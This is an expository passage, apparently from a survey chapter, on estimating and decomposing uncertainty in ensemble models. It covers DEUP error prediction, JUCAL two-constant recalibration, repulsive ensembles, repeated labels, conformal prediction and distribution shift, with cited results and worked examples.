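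Biases within a region can cancel too. The ensemble that Jiménez and colleagues trained missed about six oscillations in a tenth of the input range, and in a region of that width its errors above and below the curve would largely offset each other. Smaller regions avoid this but require more labels. For a classifier, 300 predictions without a mistake are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that a region's error rate is below about 1%. Splitting each of the 14 inputs of the taxi data in two would create 16,384 regions, and checking them all to that standard would take about 4.9 million labels, four times the size of the training set.

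Someone has to choose a few regions, using either knowledge of the problem or the ensemble's own outputs, as in the lookup table of Linander and colleagues. The check can find bias from any cause, including misspecification and shared training. It can miss a bias confined to a small part of a region, and it gives no information about regions without labels.

### Training a second model to predict the error

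A second model can learn where the errors are, so that nobody has to draw the regions by hand. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, propose this under the name Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. They define epistemic uncertainty as excess risk, the expected loss of a prediction minus the expected loss of the best possible prediction. For squared error, this is the squared distance between the predicted mean and the true mean, so it includes bias. With a fixed training set, the method has four steps:

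1. Train the main model, which can be a single network or an ensemble.
2. Record its loss on each held-out example.
3. Train a second model to predict that loss from the input. Call its output e(x).
4. Subtract an estimate a(x) of the loss that noise alone would cause, leaving u(x) = e(x) − a(x).

For the straight line, a good second model would predict a squared error of 0.121 at x = 0. Subtracting the noise variance of 0.01 leaves 0.111, the line's true squared error there. The exact posterior after 10,000 observations gave 0.00001.

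The fourth step is the difficult one because an ensemble's own aleatoric estimate already includes the bias, so it cannot serve as a(x). For the three members that predicted about 7 when the true mean was 10, subtracting that estimate would leave roughly zero, while subtracting the true noise variance would leave 9.

Lahlou and colleagues give three ways to set a(x), the estimate of the noise in the outcome at input x. If the outcomes have no noise, as in some simulations, a(x) is zero. If the outcome can be measured several times for the same input, the variance of those measurements estimates the noise. Otherwise, setting a(x) to zero gives an upper bound on the epistemic uncertainty. Ranking inputs by this bound can still be correct if the noise is similar everywhere, but if the noise varies, noisy inputs will rank too high.

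### How well predicted errors work

Predicted errors can also guide which data to collect. The main model's error at a point usually falls once that point joins the training set, so errors recorded earlier go out of date. Lahlou and colleagues record the error on each new example before training on it. They also give the second model features that change with the training set, such as the density of training data near the input and the variance of an ensemble or a Gaussian process (a Bayesian model of functions whose posterior has an exact formula). To get the second model's first training data, they repeatedly leave out part of the initial data and record the main model's errors on that part.

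"DEUP: Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction" tests DEUP on the search for the highest point of an unknown function, where each measurement should be taken at a point with a high predicted value, high uncertainty or both. On a one-dimensional function with many local peaks, starting from six measurements, an ensemble of three networks easily got stuck on a local peak. A Gaussian process needed more than 50 further measurements on average to find the highest point. On a two-dimensional function, only DEUP found it consistently within 56 measurements. On a ten-dimensional function, DEUP succeeded consistently in three runs, while the ordinary Gaussian process got stuck.

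None of these functions had noise, so the tests did not involve the subtraction. In the ten-dimensional test, the second model's only input was the Gaussian process's variance. It could learn that the variance was too small, and by how much, but it had to give the same estimate for any two points with the same variance.

A test on real data involved predicting how well the cancer drugs in each of 1,385 pairs work together. The table compares DEUP with two familiar methods and with DUE, which puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network.

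| Method | Correlation of uncertainty with actual error | Outcomes inside the 68% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.14 | 11% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.30 | 11% |
| DUE | 0.12 | 15% |
| DEUP | 0.47 | 36% |

DEUP was clearly the best of the four, but its intervals contained only about half as many outcomes as they should have. Lahlou and colleagues did not subtract noise here either, so subtracting too much noise cannot explain the low coverage.

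Lahlou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and measured the rank correlation between uncertainty and loss on photographs of house numbers. It was 0.43 for DEUP and 0.38 for a deep ensemble of five. Both methods distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 images equally well, with an AUROC of 0.93. To give DEUP's second model errors to learn from, they trained classifiers on eight of the ten classes and recorded their losses on the other two. The second model did best when given only the density, the variance and a marker for whether the example had been in the training data, without the image.

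The method can therefore find errors from any of the causes discussed so far, provided that similar errors occurred on held-out data. However, the second model can also be wrong. If it has learned nothing about some kind of input, a low error prediction there is no more reliable than the ensemble's agreement.

### Rescaling the two parts separately

Recalibration also uses held-out labels, but only to adjust the uncertainty the ensemble already reports. The usual method, temperature scaling, divides the logarithms of the averaged probabilities by one constant and converts the results back to probabilities that sum to one. A constant above 1 makes every prediction less confident. A single constant cannot correct an ensemble that overstates noise and understates epistemic uncertainty, because the two errors require opposite changes.

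JUCAL, from Heiss and colleagues, uses two constants. It works on logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. If fₘ is a member's logit and f̄ is the average over members, the new logit is

(f̄ + c₂ (fₘ − f̄)) / c₁

The constant c₂ scales the differences between members, while c₁ mainly adjusts each member's confidence. JUCAL converts the new logits into probabilities, averages them, and chooses the pair of constants with the lowest log loss on held-out examples. This takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor and requires no retraining.

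Heiss and colleagues tested it on ensembles of language models fine-tuned to classify texts. The members came from several model families, and a selection procedure had picked them for low loss. The table gives the log loss on new texts.

| Dataset | 5 members | 5, temperature scaling | 5, JUCAL | 50, temperature scaling | 50, JUCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.029 | 0.033 | 0.029 |
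| News | 0.168 | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.151 | 0.142 |
| SST-2 | 0.136 | 0.121 | 0.114 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| SetFit | 0.547 | 0.543 | 0.497 | 0.531 | 0.497 |
| Tweet | 0.510 | 0.501 | 0.477 | 0.476 | 0.468 |
| IMDB | 0.117 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.104 | 0.098 |

On four of the six datasets, ensembles of five members calibrated with JUCAL did better than ensembles of 50 calibrated with temperature scaling. The balance between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty evidently matters for these ensembles, and disagreement among their members carried useful information that temperature scaling could not capture with its single constant.

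Stretching the differences between members has little effect when the differences are tiny. Five networks gave the photograph of a dog "cat" probabilities of 0.94, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 10, these become 0.72, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.99, and the average falls only from 0.95 to 0.91. The same constants apply to every photograph, so if the members gave another photograph probabilities of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, their average would fall from 0.92 to 0.59. A c₂ large enough to expose the error on the dog photograph would make the ensemble useless wherever its members differ slightly for harmless reasons.

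If all five members gave exactly 0.95, c₂ would change nothing. Setting c₁ to 2 would lower their prediction to 0.81, but it would do the same to every correct prediction on which the members agreed at 0.95. Neither constant has any effect on the prediction for the photograph that all five networks gave a probability of 0.5.

Heiss and colleagues present this selectivity as an advantage, since c₂ can raise the uncertainty far from the training data without disturbing predictions in well-covered regions. This helps when the spread has the right pattern but the wrong size, as in Young's linear model, where the ensemble's variance was a fixed multiple of the posterior's. But because c₂ multiplies the spread, it has no effect on an error that produces no spread.

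Their data also allow an indirect check for bias. When the training data grew tenfold, the epistemic estimate of the 50-member ensembles fell on all six datasets, but the aleatoric estimate did not fall systematically. If the aleatoric estimate had included much bias that more data could remove, it should have fallen too. This comparison would not detect bias that remains after the extra data are added.

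### Making the members differ

Where the members agree for no good reason, training can push them apart. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, train all members together and add a force between them. At each step, member i's weights wᵢ move in the direction

∇ log p(wᵢ | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

where k(wᵢ, wⱼ) is close to 1 when two members have similar weights and close to 0 when they are far apart. The first term pulls each member towards a peak of the posterior, as ordinary training with a weight penalty does. The second pushes it away from its neighbours, so that the members spread out around the peak instead of all ending at the top.

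D'Angelo and Fortuin show that this particular force makes the members converge to the exact posterior as their number goes to infinity. The method therefore addresses the problem that separately trained members are not posterior samples, but it does not correct misspecification, which affects the exact posterior too.

Two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function, so distance between weights can overstate how much the ensemble members differ. D'Angelo and Fortuin also describe a version of repulsion that compares the members' outputs. In a one-dimensional regression problem, this version came closer to the reference posterior from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than either a deep ensemble or repulsion between weights, especially in the gap between clusters of data. However, it compares outputs on batches of training inputs, so the repulsion affects predictions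 for unfamiliar inputs only indirectly.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) trains several output layers on a shared network. Training fits each layer to the labelled data and makes the layers' predictions on unlabelled inputs from a new setting as independent as possible. If every cat in the training photographs is indoors and every dog is outdoors, one layer can learn to recognise the animal and another the background. The two layers will then disagree on a dog indoors. The method then uses a few labels from the new setting to choose between the layers.

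Training ensemble members to disagree helps when they would otherwise agree because training prefers one of several patterns that fit the data equally well. But the training objective itself creates some of the disagreement, so the amount of disagreement does not measure the probability of error. The method also does not help if the network cannot learn the right pattern.

Randomised prior functions add a fixed random network to each member, which creates variation without any such pressure. Using different architectures also creates variation, and lets members differ in what they learn easily. This can reduce bias from a single network design, but the members still share their training data.

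### What forced disagreement costs

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers to test whether encouraging disagreement helps. During training, they rewarded or penalised each of four measures of disagreement at various strengths.

Rewarding disagreement improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, but reduced it in 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference in another 29%. Penalising disagreement did no harm in 74% of 149 ensembles of large networks. On ImageNet, three networks trained normally had a combined accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 71.1% under a moderate reward for disagreement and 70.2% under a strong one.

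According to Abe and colleagues, the difference arises because most predictions of a large network are confident and correct. If two members both give the right class a probability of 0.98, they can disagree more only if at least one of them becomes less confident in the right answer. Training cannot restrict the added disagreement to mistakes, since that would require knowing where the mistakes are. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the test images on which the added disagreement was greatest.

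They also formed more than 1,000 four-member ensembles from networks with different architectures. When average member quality was the same, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles with one architecture. But choosing more accurate members helped much more than mixing architectures, even though the most accurate networks disagreed least.

These experiments mainly measured the quality of the averaged prediction. Someone who wants to use disagreement as a warning signal might accept a less accurate ensemble, or use it only for warnings and make predictions with another ensemble. The images on which disagreement rose give reason to doubt that this would work well, because extra disagreement on correct predictions causes false alarms.

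Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar problem when they added a diversity penalty to their language models, and they concluded that the penalty is pointless. The spread rose at every model size, but so did the members' individual losses, and this increase largely cancelled the gain in the ensemble's loss.

Splitting the members' average loss into irreducible loss, spread and the ensemble's own reducible loss shows why a larger spread can be misleading. Suppose the irreducible loss is 0.30, the members' average loss is 0.50 and the ensemble's loss is 0.48. The spread is then 0.02, and the ensemble's reducible loss is 0.18. If a penalty raises the members' average loss to 0.53 and leaves the ensemble's at 0.48, the spread rises to 0.05. The share of the members' reducible loss that is visible as disagreement more than doubles, from 10% to 22%, but only because the penalty has added visible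 error. The ensemble's prediction still has 0.18 of reducible loss that the disagreement does not reveal.

### Several labels for one input

Repeated labels can separate noise from ignorance without relying on disagreement between models. Suppose an ensemble gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 for each of 1,000 photographs, and two people label each one independently. If the photographs are clear, the two labels always match, with about 500 pairs of "cat" and 500 pairs of "dog". If the photographs are so blurred that each label is a coin toss, only about half the pairs match. In both cases, about half of the individual labels are "cat".

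To put this in general terms, take all inputs that get the same prediction, and let p be the true probability of "cat" for each one. The fraction of single labels that say "cat" is the average of p. Because the two labels are independent once the input is fixed, the fraction of pairs that say "cat" twice is the average of p². Therefore

variance of p within the group = fraction of double cats − (fraction of cats)²

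The variance of p is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 for the clear photographs and 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for the blurred ones. If the prediction equals the average of p, this variance is also the average squared difference between the predicted and true probabilities. It includes error from bias and misspecification because the calculation compares the prediction with labels rather than with other models.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains a model to predict two labels for the same input. If the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, seeing the first label does not help it predict the second. The amount by which the first label changes the second prediction therefore measures the model's epistemic uncertainty. If the predictions for pairs are calibrated, the variance calculated from them is guaranteed to equal the average squared error of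 the predicted probabilities, over all inputs that get the same prediction.

Two labels per input are enough to estimate this variance but not the entropy. Suppose the true probability is 0.2 for half the inputs in a group and 0.8 for the rest. In another group, it is 0 for 18% of inputs, 1 for 18% and 0.5 for the other 64%. Both groups have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.09, so pairs of labels have the same distribution in both. But the average noise, measured as entropy, is 0.50 nats in the first group and 0.44 in the second. Three labels per input would not distinguish the groups either, because both distributions are symmetric, but four would.

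Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to any number of labels per input in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. Their model outputs a distribution over possible values of p. The model is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs with the same output, the true values of p follow that distribution. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the average true noise across those inputs. With k labels per input, developers can test and enforce an approximate form of higher-order calibration, which gets closer to the full form as k grows.

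Both guarantees concern averages over a group. A calibrated model might give each photograph in a group a 0.95 probability of showing a cat when 95% of them clearly show cats and 5% clearly show dogs. Pairs of labels would reveal that the remaining uncertainty is reducible, but not which photographs show dogs.

The main obstacle is getting several labels for the same input. Heiss and colleagues point out that many datasets, including all of theirs, have only one. People can label a photograph again, but a patient's illness or a taxi trip happens only once. The labels must also be independent. If two annotators share a misconception, their agreement looks like an absence of noise, and the method treats their mistake as the truth.

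### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works with any model and does not assume that the model is correct. To get a 90% interval in regression, one sorts the absolute errors of the model's predictions on 999 held-out examples and uses the 900th smallest as the half-width of every interval. If a new example comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest. When it is, the outcome lies within the interval.

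The 90% coverage is an average over all inputs. Heiss and colleagues distinguish this marginal coverage from conditional coverage, which would require 90% at each input. Standard conformal methods guarantee only marginal coverage, so coverage can fall below 90% in one region of the input space if it exceeds 90% in another.

For the straight line fitted to y = x², the conformal interval has a half-width of about 0.50, almost the same as the model's own 90% interval, and still contains only about 5% of outcomes at x = 1. The conformal procedure corrects average coverage, which needed little correction here, but does not identify the inputs where the model is wrong.

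For classifiers too, a 90% coverage guarantee allows one prediction set in ten to miss the correct class, and the misses can fall on inputs where all members confidently agree on the wrong class. Methods that use the ensemble's uncertainty to adjust set size have the same weakness, because their sets stay small wherever the reported uncertainty is low. Calibrating each region separately guarantees coverage in each one but requires enough labels in every region.

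### New cases without labels

Under distribution shift, a model's errors on held-out labeled data from the old distribution may not match its errors on new data. Each method then depends on something that stays the same between the old and new cases.

| Method | What has to hold for the new cases |
|---|---|
| Held-out checks by region | Errors within each region stay about the same |
| DEUP | The features that went with large errors on held-out data still do |
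| JUCAL | The same two constants still correct the spread |
| Repulsive ensembles | The model class contains the truth and the prior is reasonable |
| Disagreement on unlabelled inputs | One of the patterns that the training produces is right |
| Repeated labels | The calibration for pairs or larger groups of labels still holds |
| Conformal prediction | Old and new examples come from the same source |

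After some shifts, old labeled data can still be used to estimate the model's error. Suppose the straight-line model is applied where x always lies between 0.9 and 1. If the relationship between x and y has not changed, the old labels in that range are still valid. About 50 of 1,000 held-out examples fall there, and their average squared error, about 0.34, is a valid estimate for the new use. A more general form of this correction gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones, but it works only where the old data include such examples.

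Unlabelled inputs can show that the inputs have changed, for instance through the density estimate that DEUP uses, but they do not show whether the predictions are wrong. Heiss and colleagues give the example of an electronic component that fails in every training case above 100°C, where the training data stop at 120°C. A reading of 500°C is far outside the data, but it is still safe to predict that the component will fail, given what is known about how heat affects electronics.

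Without such knowledge, the data may not determine the size of the error, as in Young's example with the hidden bit. Suppose the true curve follows x² up to x = 1, then either continues as x² or stays at 1. At x = 1.2, the squared error of the straight line is about 1.23 if the curve continues as x² and 0.44 if it stays at 1. Any method that uses only the old labels and the new inputs gives the same estimate in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one of them.
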